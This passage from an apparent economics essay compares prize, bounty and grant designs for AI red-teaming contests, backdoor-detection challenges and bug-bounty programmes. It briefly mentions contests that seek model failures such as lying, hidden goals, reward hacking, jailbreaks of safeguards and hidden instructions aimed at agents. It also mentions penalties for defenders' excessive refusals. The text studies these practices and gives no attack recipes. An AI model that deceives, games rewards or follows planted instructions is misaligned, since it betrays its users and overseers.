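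All 12 teams searched for the same five strings, so they duplicated each other's work. This would be wasteful if the organiser only wanted the strings, but it matters less when the organiser wants to compare methods, and the entries used very different ones.

### Judges reward novelty

A contest can also pay for finding problems that nobody has reported before. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and offered $500,000 for new kinds of failure in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The failures OpenAI was looking for included lying, hidden goals and exploiting flawed reward signals (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025).

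A team could submit up to five findings within three weeks. Under the rules that Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025) set out in *Red-Teaming Challenge*, judges rated each finding from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- how severe the harm would be
- how many people it could affect
- how new the finding was
- how reliably others could reproduce it
- how much the method of discovery taught other testers.

They also rated the clarity of the whole report and, if the team supplied any, the quality of its code.

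On the novelty scale, a duplicate of a known problem scored 0, a simple variation 1, known elements in a new context 2, a substantially new route to failure 5, and a new class of vulnerability 10. A slightly altered version of a familiar attack would therefore earn very little for novelty, though it might still earn points on the other four scales.

The ten best teams were to receive $50,000 each. MCML, a Munich research centre, reported in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the challenge drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. One of its junior researchers, Shuo Chen, reached the top 20 with his team. Holistic AI, a company that sells software for governing AI systems, was among the ten winners. Fifteen teams, including some with honourable mentions, presented their work at an online workshop that October.

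| | SafeBench | Backdoor contest | OpenAI challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total prize money | $250,000 | $7,000 | $500,000 |
| Number of prizes | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Entries | nearly 100 | 12 valid | over 600 |
| Average chance of a prize | about 8% | 25% | under 2% |
| Prize money per entry | about $2,500 | $583 | about $830 |

If each entry to OpenAI's challenge took one person a 40-hour week, the prize money averaged about $21 an hour. On the same assumption, the 2020 electricity contest paid €2.50 an hour. That is an average, and more than 98% of the entries earned no cash.

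A contest that pays for novelty must clearly distinguish new failures from known ones. OpenAI had tested the model internally before releasing it. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, Weedon (2025) objects that participants couldn't tell which vulnerabilities already counted as known, or whether anyone had fixed them. A team could spend three weeks on a finding and then score 0 for novelty. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing a list of known failures, unless the list would help attackers.

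Weedon, who used to lead red teaming at the games company Niantic, also objects that the search for dramatic new failures can draw attention away from harm that is already happening, such as the poorer performance of models in some languages. She seems right about the incentives. A participant who showed that a familiar failure was much more common than anyone had thought would score poorly on novelty, although a developer might learn more from that finding than from a rare new failure.

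Teams stored each finding in a private file until the deadline. If two teams had found the same thing, the rules used the time of each file's last edit to decide priority. This gave teams a reason to write findings down early, but they couldn't see each other's files and might spend the rest of the contest on a problem that another team had already solved.

Most entries seem to have arrived late. One team's saved copy of the rules, apparently from while the contest was still running, lists 5,555 participants and 207 submissions. By then about 94% of the eventual participants had signed up, but only about a third of the eventual entries were in. A single closing date can therefore delay useful reports about a model already in public use. These figures don't show that anyone deliberately held findings back, since people often finish at the deadline anyway.

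OpenAI's judging panel had seven members, three from OpenAI and four others, including researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The timetable allowed 16 days for judging. If each judge had spent an hour on each entry, as in the SafeBench estimate, each would have needed 600 hours, but 16 days contain only 384. The panel must have divided the entries, filtered them or read them quickly.

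ndurner writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the jurors volunteered their time. After receiving an honourable mention, ndurner was preparing a longer technical report to clarify and extend the submission. Judges in such a short contest see early work, and checking a finding can take longer than reading about it.

The limit of five findings per team saved the judges reading time, but a team with eight good findings had to leave out three. That is a bad tradeoff for a developer that wants to know about every serious failure.

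### Speed and breadth earn separate payments

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, has split its prize money among several goals. In one contest, participants tried to make five anonymous AI models give harmful answers that their safeguards were supposed to prevent. The published prize schedule divided $40,000 into four parts.

| Part | Total | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
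| Overall ranking | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people with the most successes |
| Number of successes | $15,000 | $3,000 per model, shared in proportion to successes on that model |
| Speed and breadth | $10,000 | People who succeed at least once on every model, in order of arrival |
| First success | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 people who had never succeeded before |

The speed payments follow a formula. The nth person to succeed on all five models receives

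max(50, 1000 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ + T/5) dollars

where T is the number of minutes since the previous payout. The basic amount falls by 15% with every payout, while the waiting bonus grows by 20 cents a minute, or $12 an hour, until somebody claims it. The payout can't fall below $50.

| Payout | Claimed at once | After one hour | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,000 | $1,012 | $1,288 |
| 10th | $232 | $244 | $520 |
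| 20th | $50 | $58 | $334 |

The formula would give the twentieth person $45.60, so the $50 minimum applies for the first 22 minutes. If each person claimed immediately after the last, the $10,000 would pay about 91 people. With a day between claims, it would pay about 14. The sponsor therefore spends more per person when the task turns out to be hard, without having to predict the difficulty.

A rising offer also gives people a reason to wait. Suppose a participant is ready to claim the first payout of $1,000. Waiting an hour adds $12, but if somebody else claims in the meantime, the next payout starts at $850. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is below about 7%. For the tenth payout, the drop to the next one is just $35, so waiting is worthwhile if that chance is below about 26%.

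The temptation to wait weakens as the bonus grows, because a rival's claim resets it to zero. Once the tenth payout has gone unclaimed for a day, waiting another hour is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken is under 4%. The rule therefore works well in a crowded contest, but less well when there are only a few participants who can guess each other's progress. A lower hourly bonus would discourage waiting but also take longer to attract people to a difficult task.

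The $3,000 for each model is instead divided in proportion to each person's share of the successes. In Gray Swan's example, someone who achieves 30 of the 300 successes on a model receives 10% of the money, or $300, which is $10 per success. If only 20 attempts succeeded on a model, each would be worth $150, so people have a reason to move on from the easy models. Unlike an ordinary bounty, this costs the sponsor a fixed amount.

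The schedule does not lower the payment for using the same trick repeatedly. Participants may not share their methods until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes, which prevents copying but not independent rediscovery. Thirty successes may therefore represent anywhere from one to thirty different weaknesses. OpenAI's rules are much stricter about duplicates, but applying them requires expert judges who can identify duplicates.

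Gray Swan uses an automatic grader, so a participant learns immediately whether an attempt succeeded. However, people could learn to satisfy the grader without making the model do anything dangerous. The rules exclude parody and require the model to produce most of the harmful content itself, and a reviewer can disqualify an entry that breaks them. Participants also had to write every attempt by hand, since someone using a script to generate thousands of attempts could otherwise win most of the shared money.

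First place and twentieth place receive the same $500 ranking prize. This gives someone around twenty-fifth place a strong reason to continue, but a leader who is safely ahead can't win more ranking prize money by doing more.

The first-success awards are for newcomers, who have little chance against experienced testers but may return if they earn something. However, Gray Swan pays out only sums above $100 at the end of a contest and carries smaller ones forward, so a newcomer who wins only the $100 award may have to win again before receiving it.

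The HackAPrompt contest also mixes its rewards. Learn Prompting, the company that runs it, advertised $15,000 for successful attacks, $20,000 for the shortest ones and $15,000 for the funniest, strangest or most unusual. A prize for brevity is easy to score but makes people spend time shortening attacks that already work. The prize for unusual entries encourages people to try different kinds of attack instead, but somebody has to decide what counts as unusual.

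In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that participants test how AI agents, which browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, respond to hidden instructions in material the agents read. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Staggered releases let latecomers start new scenarios at the same time as everyone else, and can produce some findings before the contest ends.

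Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, participants could usually break models, even the best-protected ones, within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill, and he thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the contest's online community, but he said keeping them involved had taken a lot of work. The company now offers beginners' exercises outside the main contests, which, unlike a bigger first prize, make it easier for newcomers to enter.

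### Paying participants' costs

The backdoor contest provides the clearest evidence for helping directly with entry costs. Besides the $7,000 in prizes, the organisers offered computing grants of 500 Swiss francs each, enough for about 100 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Five teams, mostly made up of bachelor's students, applied, and all received grants. Two of them took second and third place, and Rando and colleagues write that neither could have taken part without the grant.

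If all five teams used their full allowance, the computing cost 2,500 francs. The organisers got two of their three winning teams for well under half the value of the prizes. The contest was small and had no comparison group, but the result fits the theory that a modest subsidy can attract as many participants as a much larger prize. The subsidy also reached people whom a larger prize might have missed, since the chance of winning $8,000 in three months doesn't help a student who can't pay for computing today.

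For a typical participant, the grant was worth about as much as the expected prize. The $7,000 in prizes averaged $583 across the 12 valid entries, but a team had to beat most of the others to receive anything, whereas the grant was certain. Providing computing rather than cash also reduced the risk that somebody would take the money and do nothing.

The organizers also made it easier to enter by giving participants working code for loading the models, scoring a string and preparing an entry. Winners could apply for travel grants to present at the conference that hosted the contest. All three winning teams attended, two of them with a grant, and the participants valued the chance to meet researchers in the field. Five of the report's seven authors came from the winning teams, so they also gained a publication.

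Richard and colleagues advise organisers who run participants' code on their own machines to estimate computing needs early and limit the number of entries if necessary. They add that cloud companies are relatively willing to donate computing. Some contests hold a preliminary round so that only promising teams use expensive resources in the final.

Larger sponsors sometimes pay most of a team's costs before the contest starts. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a tournament on AI coding assistants, for which Amazon selected ten university teams to build either automated attackers or defences. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, with more for the winners. Amazon thus committed about $2.5 million before it knew how the teams would perform.

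Amazon deducted points for excessive refusals and checked that the code still worked, so defenders could not score well with a safe but useless model that refused every request. It also assessed how varied the attacks were, which discouraged attackers from repeating one successful approach.

The US defence research agency DARPA used an intermediate prize to fund the next stage of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that each of the seven finalists received $2 million in August 2024, and that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each contributed over $1 million in model credits. The money let the finalists hire people and improve their systems before the final.

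Helping participants would add little to what many organisers already spend. In L2RPN, the 2020 electricity contest, doubling the €30,000 for prizes, travel and the conference would have raised the total cost by less than 8%. The extra €30,000 could have paid for nearly 60 computing grants of the size used in the backdoor contest, enough for about one in five participants.

Everything else in L2RPN cost twelve times as much as the prizes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that examined large prizes for AI alignment in 2022, arrived at a similar ratio. Its lowest cost estimate for a contest with a $1 million prize was $10 million, though it spent only about 16 hours on the investigation and described the work as preliminary.

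### When a grant is the better choice

Delaney argues for prizes because they spare the funder from paying for failures and let researchers act on what they know about their own ideas and abilities but can't prove in an application. A famous prize may also attract more effort than the cash alone would justify.

A made-up example shows how much a team's knowledge of its own chances can be worth. Suppose a benchmark costs $100,000 to build, and a funder can only find teams with a 40% chance of producing a good one. The funder would then spend an average of $250,000 in grants for each good benchmark. A team that knows it has an 80% chance would break even on average with a prize of $125,000, half the grant cost.

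That advantage shrinks if the team expects competition. With one equally good rival, and the winner chosen at random if both succeed, the team would need a prize of about $208,000 to break even. With two such rivals it would need about $302,000, which is more than the grants cost. If the funder could recognise the 80% team from its record, a grant would cost $125,000 per good benchmark, without duplicating work or requiring the team to risk its own money.

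Delaney accepts the objection that most teams don't have $100,000 to risk. He adds that researchers may be more cautious than society would want, because they lose a great deal when an attempt fails, even if it was worth making. Rethink Priorities notes that a salary buys close to full-time work, whereas a prize may buy ten hours of someone's spare time.

Grants can offer far more money than prizes. In its call for evaluation projects, open until April 2025, Open Philanthropy expected typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. SafeBench's top prize was a quarter of the low end of that range. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would challenge world-class experts, with tasks that might take them days. A team seems unlikely to build such a test in its spare time for an 8% chance of a prize.

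Delaney also suggests that funders whose investments are growing quickly would do better to pay a prize later than a grant now, which might more than double what they can offer. A reader replied under the essay that participants who can get the same return on their own money will value a delayed prize correspondingly less. The argument therefore works only for funders who expect to earn higher returns than the people they hope to attract. Participants who have to borrow or live on savings will probably need a larger prize still to make up for the wait.

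The choice also depends on whether anyone can recognise success. Delaney considers prizes promising for hardware that verifies how data centres use their AI chips, because engineers can specify in detail what a device has to do. He is doubtful about a detailed technical prize for solving alignment, and thinks AI policy is a poor fit because a good policy project is hard to define. Rethink Priorities similarly wants participants to know what a winning solution requires, rather than having to persuade five particular researchers that an idea will work. Grant panels also make subjective choices, but an unsuccessful applicant has spent only a few days on a proposal, rather than months on the research.

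Prizes can also discourage people from sharing partial results, so different teams repeat the same intermediate steps. Delaney proposes also paying teams for those steps if they publish them. An organiser could do the same for informative failures, which don't count towards a ranking but would save other participants time if published.

Organisers can combine grants and prizes, as Amazon and DARPA did. For those with less money, a more realistic model is the backdoor contest, where anyone may apply for a computing grant. The grant covers the one cost that keeps capable people out, and the prize still rewards those who do well.

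The organisers of that contest still weren't sure it had been worth the trouble. Rando and colleagues write that security contests take a lot of time and often bring their organisers little reward. They doubt whether the findings do much to advance research, and ask whether the field needs better contest formats or whether machine-learning security contests have a more general problem.

We can't answer that question from one contest with 12 valid entries, and its best methods depended on unusually convenient conditions. The organisers got a public collection of models with known backdoors, but they had built most of it themselves before anyone entered. Participants benefited more clearly, since students who couldn't have paid for their own computing took two of the three prizes, presented at a research conference and became authors of a paper. The contest was a good, inexpensive way to bring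 newcomers into the field, but an organiser who mainly wanted a practical method for detecting backdoors might have done better to give an experienced team a grant.

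## Whether larger rewards bring more or better researchers

A sponsor who prefers a prize or a bounty to a grant still has to decide how much to offer. In the simple contest model, doubling a prize attracts 41% more entrants. But the model treats all entrants as equally able, so a sponsor can't use it to tell whether more money also attracts better researchers.

The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where many companies offer rewards for finding security flaws, called *bug bounties*. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade with little change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who all had access to Google's internal records through their posts there, used the increase to measure how researchers respond to money.

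### Google triples its top reward

The data cover January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 bugs from 487 researchers. Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed security flaws, excluding duplicates, because most reports lead to nothing. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose reward tables stayed about the same. These contributed 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

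| | Main programme | Comparison programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs per month before July 2024 | 35.4 | 14.9 |
| Bugs per month afterwards | 48.3 | 16.5 |
| Change in bugs | +37% | +11% |
| Average payment per bug before | $1,507 | $1,783 |
| Average payment per bug afterwards | $4,175 | $3,142 |
| Change in payment | +177% | +76% |

The number of bugs rose 37% while the average payment rose 177%, which gives an elasticity of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.45). If the relationship is causal, a 10% rise in the average payment brings about 2% more bugs. That is expensive for a sponsor who only wants more bugs. Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each of the 13 additional bugs.

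The evidence for a causal effect on the total is weak. The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but it would also include any growth already under way. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for a sudden jump in July 2024. They estimated a jump of 13.1 bugs a month, with an interval from −2.5 to 28.6, so the true effect could be zero. A test for a steeper trend after July was also inconclusive. But bugs can take months to find, so even a real effect might not show up as a jump.

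The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% without any change in the reward table, presumably because people happened to find more valuable bugs. The same could have happened in the main programme. If the higher rewards led people to more serious bugs, that also raised the average payment, and the elasticity understates how strongly people responded to the new rewards.

### The extra money brought better findings

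Google's reviewers assign each bug a *tier*, based on the importance of the affected system, and a *severity*, based on how much damage the attack could do. They also label reports of exceptional quality *high-merit*.

| Type of finding | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

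An earlier version of the paper estimated an elasticity of 2.16 for high-merit reports and 0.26 for high-severity bugs. Both versions support the conclusion that reports of bugs in the most important systems responded far more strongly to rewards than bug reports in general.

The estimate of 7.24 is based on so few bugs that a handful of lucky finds would change it a great deal. Top-tier bugs rose from 0.33 a month to 3.33, or about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The estimate also can't be a general rule, since we shouldn't expect another doubling of the reward to produce eight times as many top-tier bugs.

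Google also redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts, so some of the increase could reflect a change in how reviewers sorted bugs. The rise in high-merit reports is reassuring because that label depends on the quality of the report, not the system it concerns.

The severity of reported flaws hardly changed after Google raised its rewards, which seems odd if better researchers were arriving. But Google raised rewards most for its most important systems and barely changed them for the least important ones. Researchers apparently moved to the systems where rewards had risen most. A safety organiser could likewise raise rewards only for the failures it most wants to hear about.

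### A few productive newcomers

Wang and colleagues separated newcomers, who hadn't submitted a report since at least 2018, from veterans. The number of newcomers per month didn't noticeably increase after July 2024, and the number who found at least one bug in their first six months grew only slightly. But newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in either the preceding six months or the same months of 2023. A small group of highly productive people accounted for the difference.

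The veterans as a group found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, but not more bugs overall. The higher reward seems to have shifted their work toward the more valuable ones.

Most newcomers never find a valid bug, which probably explains why their number stayed flat. For a beginner with a 0.1% chance of earning the top reward, for example, the increase raised the expected payment from $31 to $101, which is hardly a reason to start. For an expert with a 20% chance, it raised the expected payment from about $6,300 to $20,200, enough to justify several weeks away from other paid work. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't ask newcomers why they had come.

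The expert in this example also resembles the salaried specialist from the participation condition, who did not enter because their time was worth so much elsewhere. A larger reward changes the decision to enter for people with both a good chance of success and well-paid alternatives.

### What else changed in 2024

In October 2024, three months after the increase, Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, with similarly high rewards. The main programme had previously covered these products, which had accounted for about 40% of its bugs. Wang and colleagues counted both programmes together, so publicity for the launch may have caused part of the rise.

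When they removed all cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, but the number of top-tier and high-merit bugs still rose significantly. The finding about quality is therefore much firmer than the one about quantity.

Google also ran a large event in October and offered a grant in December, both for top researchers. The study excludes bugs that came from the event or the grant. This exclusion probably made the effect of the reward look smaller, since the best researchers were spending some of their time on work that wasn't counted.

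The study cannot show how much of Google's gain came from other companies. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no major competitor raised its rewards in the same months, so Google became more attractive by comparison. If every company had tripled its rewards at once, the same experts could not have moved to all of them. The study also doesn't show whether Google's own engineers would have found the bugs anyway.

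Bug counts kept rising in 2025, but by then other companies had raised their rewards and researchers were using AI tools to look for bugs. The number of top-tier and high-merit bugs in the main programme tapered off later that year. Researchers may have found the easier ones in 2024, in which case part of the gain was a one-off.

### Lower estimates from HackerOne

In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) made the first published estimate of this elasticity. They used records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. The data contain over 3,800 monthly observations from 2014 to 2020 and more than 50,000 valid reports.

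Sridhar and Ng found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the typical programme. It received four valid reports a month, and doubling its average bounty would have brought about half a report more a month. They conclude that money is not the main motive for most hackers, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty.

This figure is close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs. It differs from Google's figures for top-tier and high-merit bugs, but Sridhar and Ng could not calculate equivalents because they had no reliable measure of severity. An average over all reports can easily hide a strong response to rewards among the few most important ones.

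Sridhar and Ng also think their figure is probably too low. If one company pays $2,000 for bugs that take a week to find and another pays $200 for bugs that take an hour, the first will receive fewer reports despite paying more. Without data on difficulty, money would appear to have little effect. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same programme before and after it changed its rewards.

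HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners respond least to the size of the bounty because they want exposure, while the best hackers respond more because they have other opportunities. Google's results fit this well. But this is the managers' impression, and the HackerOne estimates don't separate hackers by skill.

A low elasticity doesn't prove that people care little about money. Even someone who works only for money can't find twice as many bugs just because each pays twice as much. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 HackerOne programmes and concluded that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one of them. After the initial rush, the rate of discovery fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme's rate at 50 weeks would be about 40% of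 its rate at five.

Researchers moved to newly launched programmes, even though bugs found later in the old ones paid more on average. An organiser who wants more findings may therefore get more by adding new systems to test than by raising rewards for the old ones.

The evidence on how much programmes compete for researchers is mixed. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes draw researchers away from existing ones, and so did the earlier Stanford version of *Hacking for Good*. In the published version, Sridhar and Ng report no statistically significant effect.

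### What bug hunters say about money

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) first asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their decisions. In a second survey, 159 people rated the resulting 54 factors. The researchers then interviewed 24 hunters to find out why those factors mattered.

Money came first among the ten benefits, with a score of 0.191, ahead of learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Reputation came second from last, above only merchandise and other non-cash rewards. The scores come from a model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a hunter ranks factor A above factor B is

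A's score / (A's score + B's score)

Money would therefore rank above learning in 53% of comparisons, above enjoyment in 58%, and above improving security for others in 75%. It is the most important single benefit, but only slightly ahead of learning.

Reputation ranked surprisingly low, given that TopCoder's contestants seemed to work hard for their ratings. One possible reason is that the survey listed career opportunities separately, and these ranked higher. Hunters may value points mainly for the jobs that a good record can bring. People also find it easier to tell a researcher that they want to learn than that they want to be admired.

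When choosing between programmes, hunters ranked scope (the range of systems they may test) above the reward. A broad scope gives them a better chance of finding something. Their worst problems were slow replies and disappointing decisions about a bug's severity or the payment. An advertised $50,000 reward is worth much less to someone who expects reviewers to take months and then downgrade the finding.

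The survey reached people who were already active. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed those who wanted to take part but couldn't. For the same reason, the survey missed people who looked at the rewards and decided to do something else.

### The claim that money matters little to scientists

Organisers sometimes argue that scientific contests don't need large prizes. The argument has four steps:

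1. Capable researchers already have reasons to take part, such as learning, access to data and the wish to be useful.
2. These reasons are strong enough to fill a contest without a large prize.
3. Extra money adds little, and may even weaken the other motives.
4. Organisers should therefore spend their money on something else.

Even in a commercial market like bug hunting, learning is nearly as strong a motive as money, and eight of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said other motives mattered more to them than pay.

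Medical data challenges offer some evidence that a challenge can last for decades without using a large sum to attract people. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (Clifford, 2020) draws on the PhysioNet challenges, which ask researchers to solve clinical problems with shared patient data, such as classifying heart rhythms from 30-second recordings (2017) or predicting sepsis six hours before doctors would suspect it (2019). The organisers reportedly never advertised prize amounts in about 20 years.

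The organisers had records only of the people who entered. A hospital statistician who would have entered for $50,000, but spent the summer consulting instead, would not appear in them. To learn whether larger prizes would have attracted more or better researchers, the organisers would have needed to vary the prize and compare the entrants.

The people a contest fails to attract matter more because Clifford wants independent approaches. He argues that every algorithm has blind spots and that combining many independent ones gives the best results. He worries that researchers increasingly build minor variations on the same public code. A contest that appeals mainly to academics may attract plenty of teams and still miss people who would approach the problem differently.

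Academics often get more than prize money from entering a challenge. A university may pay their salaries while they work on an entry, and a publication can help them get their next grant. PhysioNet also gives them medical data that they could hardly collect themselves. A small prize is less likely to be enough if a safety challenge can't offer publication or valuable data.

Payment can weaken someone's other reasons for doing a task, an effect called *crowding out*. In a field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli students who collected donations for charity raised less when they received 1% of the money than when they received nothing. Students who received 10% raised more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid students. The small payment may have led students to see the work as a badly paid job.

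This is a reason to be careful with token payments. It is weaker evidence against large prizes, because raising an existing reward is different from paying volunteers for the first time. Google's bug hunters already expected to be paid, and Google received more of the best findings after it tripled the top reward, so any crowding out wasn't strong enough to prevent that increase. A researcher who reviews safety tests as a favour might react differently to an offer of $20.

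Clifford also thinks leading researchers would hardly attempt ambitious work if they weren't overconfident, since the chance of success is remote. Overconfidence helps explain why people enter contests with poor odds, and it means a prize could attract more of them than its true expected value would suggest. Someone who has a 5% chance of winning $50,000 but believes it is 20% will act as if entering were worth $10,000 rather than $2,500.

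Even if the first three steps of the argument were true of most scientists, the conclusion wouldn't follow. In Google's programme, larger rewards barely changed the total number of findings but strongly increased the number of the most valuable ones. An organiser who needs a few exceptional people should consider what would attract them, even if other things motivate most scientists.

### From software bugs to AI safety

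The closest parallel in safety work is a bounty for specific failures in an AI system. Some of the same people could do both kinds of work, and the organiser can likewise pay more for the most serious findings. I expect Google's main result to carry over, at least in direction, with higher rewards for serious failures bringing in more reports of them.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Google had a long-running programme and a published table of rewards, and its engineers could usually reproduce a bug and identify the code that caused it. An AI model may fail on one attempt and behave well on the next, and reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was harmful, as the annotators did in NIST's ARIA pilot. Researchers will discount a large reward if they can't tell what will qualify for it. Clearer rules and faster decisions could then do more than extra money, particularly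 since bug hunters already complain most about disputes and slow replies.

AI safety evaluation challenges may also have fewer people to attract. Google could draw experts from a large international market where many companies pay for similar skills. Someone who can design a sound test for deceptive behaviour in AI models has had fewer places to practise. In the short run, a higher reward might mostly move the same specialists from one safety project to another. Over several years, it could persuade people to learn the skills, but a study covering six months can't show this.

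The evidence applies less directly to benchmarks and research contests. A bug hunter can stop after a fruitless weekend, while a team building a benchmark may work for months before learning whether it will be paid. In a contest, unlike a bounty, part of the incentive from a larger prize also disappears as more entrants compete for it.

Established researchers may consider a contest's judges and criteria as well as its prize. If the criteria are subjective and the researchers have never heard of the judges, a very large prize could make the contest look less serious to them. Recruiting respected judges might attract these researchers for less money than adding $50,000 to the prize.

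In 2025, Google added AI products to its abuse programme, one of the two in the comparison group. The number of high-merit reports there increased, and most of the additional reports concerned those products. Wang and colleagues don't estimate the effect of pay on these reports, but the increase suggests that skilled researchers will turn to AI systems when a bounty covers them.

### Machine-written reports

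Larger rewards also attract people who send in large numbers of worthless reports, and AI has made this very easy. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how platforms responded to a surge in these reports. One platform, Bugcrowd, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks.

Larger bounties also make spam more attractive. Suppose someone uses AI to write 1,000 reports at $1 each, and one happens to describe a real bug that earns a $5,000 bounty. The sender makes $4,000. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, the company spends 250 hours on them. Tripling the bounty would raise the sender's profit to $14,000.

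Some organisers have stopped paying. According to Oyama and colleagues, curl, an open-source data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer had acknowledged months earlier that even lowering the reward would make the work less attractive to some highly skilled researchers. Ending payment takes away the motive for spam, along with the reward that seems to matter most to the best researchers.

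Others have kept the money and made it harder to submit:

| Organiser | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | A report must include a working demonstration of the bug |
| Immunefi | Newcomers may send one report a day until one of their reports earns money |
| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit, which they lose if the report is spam |
| Code4rena | People with a poor record may submit fewer reports |
| Node.js | Newcomers without a record may not submit at all |

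Node.js's rule would be a poor choice for a challenge meant to find unknown talent. Much of the gain in Google's programme came from newcomers, and the rule would have turned away those with no record elsewhere.

A deposit is better targeted. In the example, a deposit of $5 per report would cost the spammer $4,995 and turn the $4,000 profit into a loss of $995. Cantina returns the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith, so an honest researcher loses only the use of the money for a while. But the deposit has to grow with the reward. With a $15,000 bounty, the spammer would still make about $9,000 after losing the $5 deposits, and only a deposit of just over $14 per report would make the scheme unprofitable. Researchers without easy access to banking may struggle with even a small deposit.

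Demanding proof can also cause problems. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which reviewers refused to pay for reports of leaked private keys without evidence that someone could exploit the keys. The researchers could have supplied that evidence only by carrying out a real attack. A safety bounty could create the same problem if it required proof that a model's dangerous advice works.

To study the drawbacks of such rules, Oyama and colleagues built a model in which experts and criminals race to find the same bugs. Experts join until their expected gain from searching just covers the burden of the rules. Criminals never submit reports, so the rules don't affect them. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to nine. The remaining experts search harder, but not enough to make up for those who left, so criminals find more bugs first.

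Under the stricter rules, the company saves time because it has fewer reports to check. If checking were no burden, the rules would raise its total costs from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. They reduce its total costs only once the checking burden per unit of search effort exceeds about 0.21, a figure that doesn't convert directly into dollars or hours. The threshold is higher for companies that would lose more in an attack, so those companies should be the most willing to put up with some spam.

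The model assumes that the number of reports grows with the experts' search effort, so it poorly describes people who generate reports without searching. A rule that stopped only those people would save reviewers' time without driving away experts. A small refundable deposit is closer to such a rule than a requirement that takes every researcher days to meet.

Some companies are still raising their rewards. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top security bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a round of AI-assisted security testing with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Google's results suggest that OpenAI should expect a few more serious findings rather than a general rise in valid reports. OpenAI may gain less than Google did, because Google's main competitors apparently left their rewards unchanged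 when Google raised its own.

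## Paying people who contribute data and test questions

A company that pays for a bug report gets most of the benefit itself, but a shared dataset also helps people who paid nothing for it, so each of them can wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call something a *public good* when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because the supplier bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

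### Why useful data stays private

Suppose each of ten laboratories has recorded how AI agents fail on its tests. Cleaning and documenting its set of records would cost each laboratory $20,000, and each set would be worth $5,000 to each of the other nine. Sharing one set would therefore create $45,000 of value for $20,000. But the laboratory that shares it would get none of that value, since it already has its own data.

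If all ten laboratories share their data, each gains $45,000 from the others and spends $20,000, which leaves $25,000. A laboratory that keeps its data while the other nine share gains the full $45,000. Each laboratory does better by keeping its data whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, none of them shares.

A rival may also use the shared data to publish first. If an unfinished paper is worth $30,000 to a laboratory, and sharing the data gives a rival a 20% chance of publishing first, sharing costs the laboratory another $6,000 on average. The laboratory can avoid this cost by sharing the data only after its paper is out, but then everyone else gets the data a year late.

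Incompatible formats add to the cost. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in computer simulations of atoms. Each project has good reasons for its technical settings, but small differences in these settings often make the datasets numerically incompatible. AI test results have a similar weakness, because a score can depend on the wording of the prompt and the tools a model may use. Paying for the data afterwards can't fix this, so an organiser has to publish a common format before people start measuring.

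### Fees, prizes, authorship and early access

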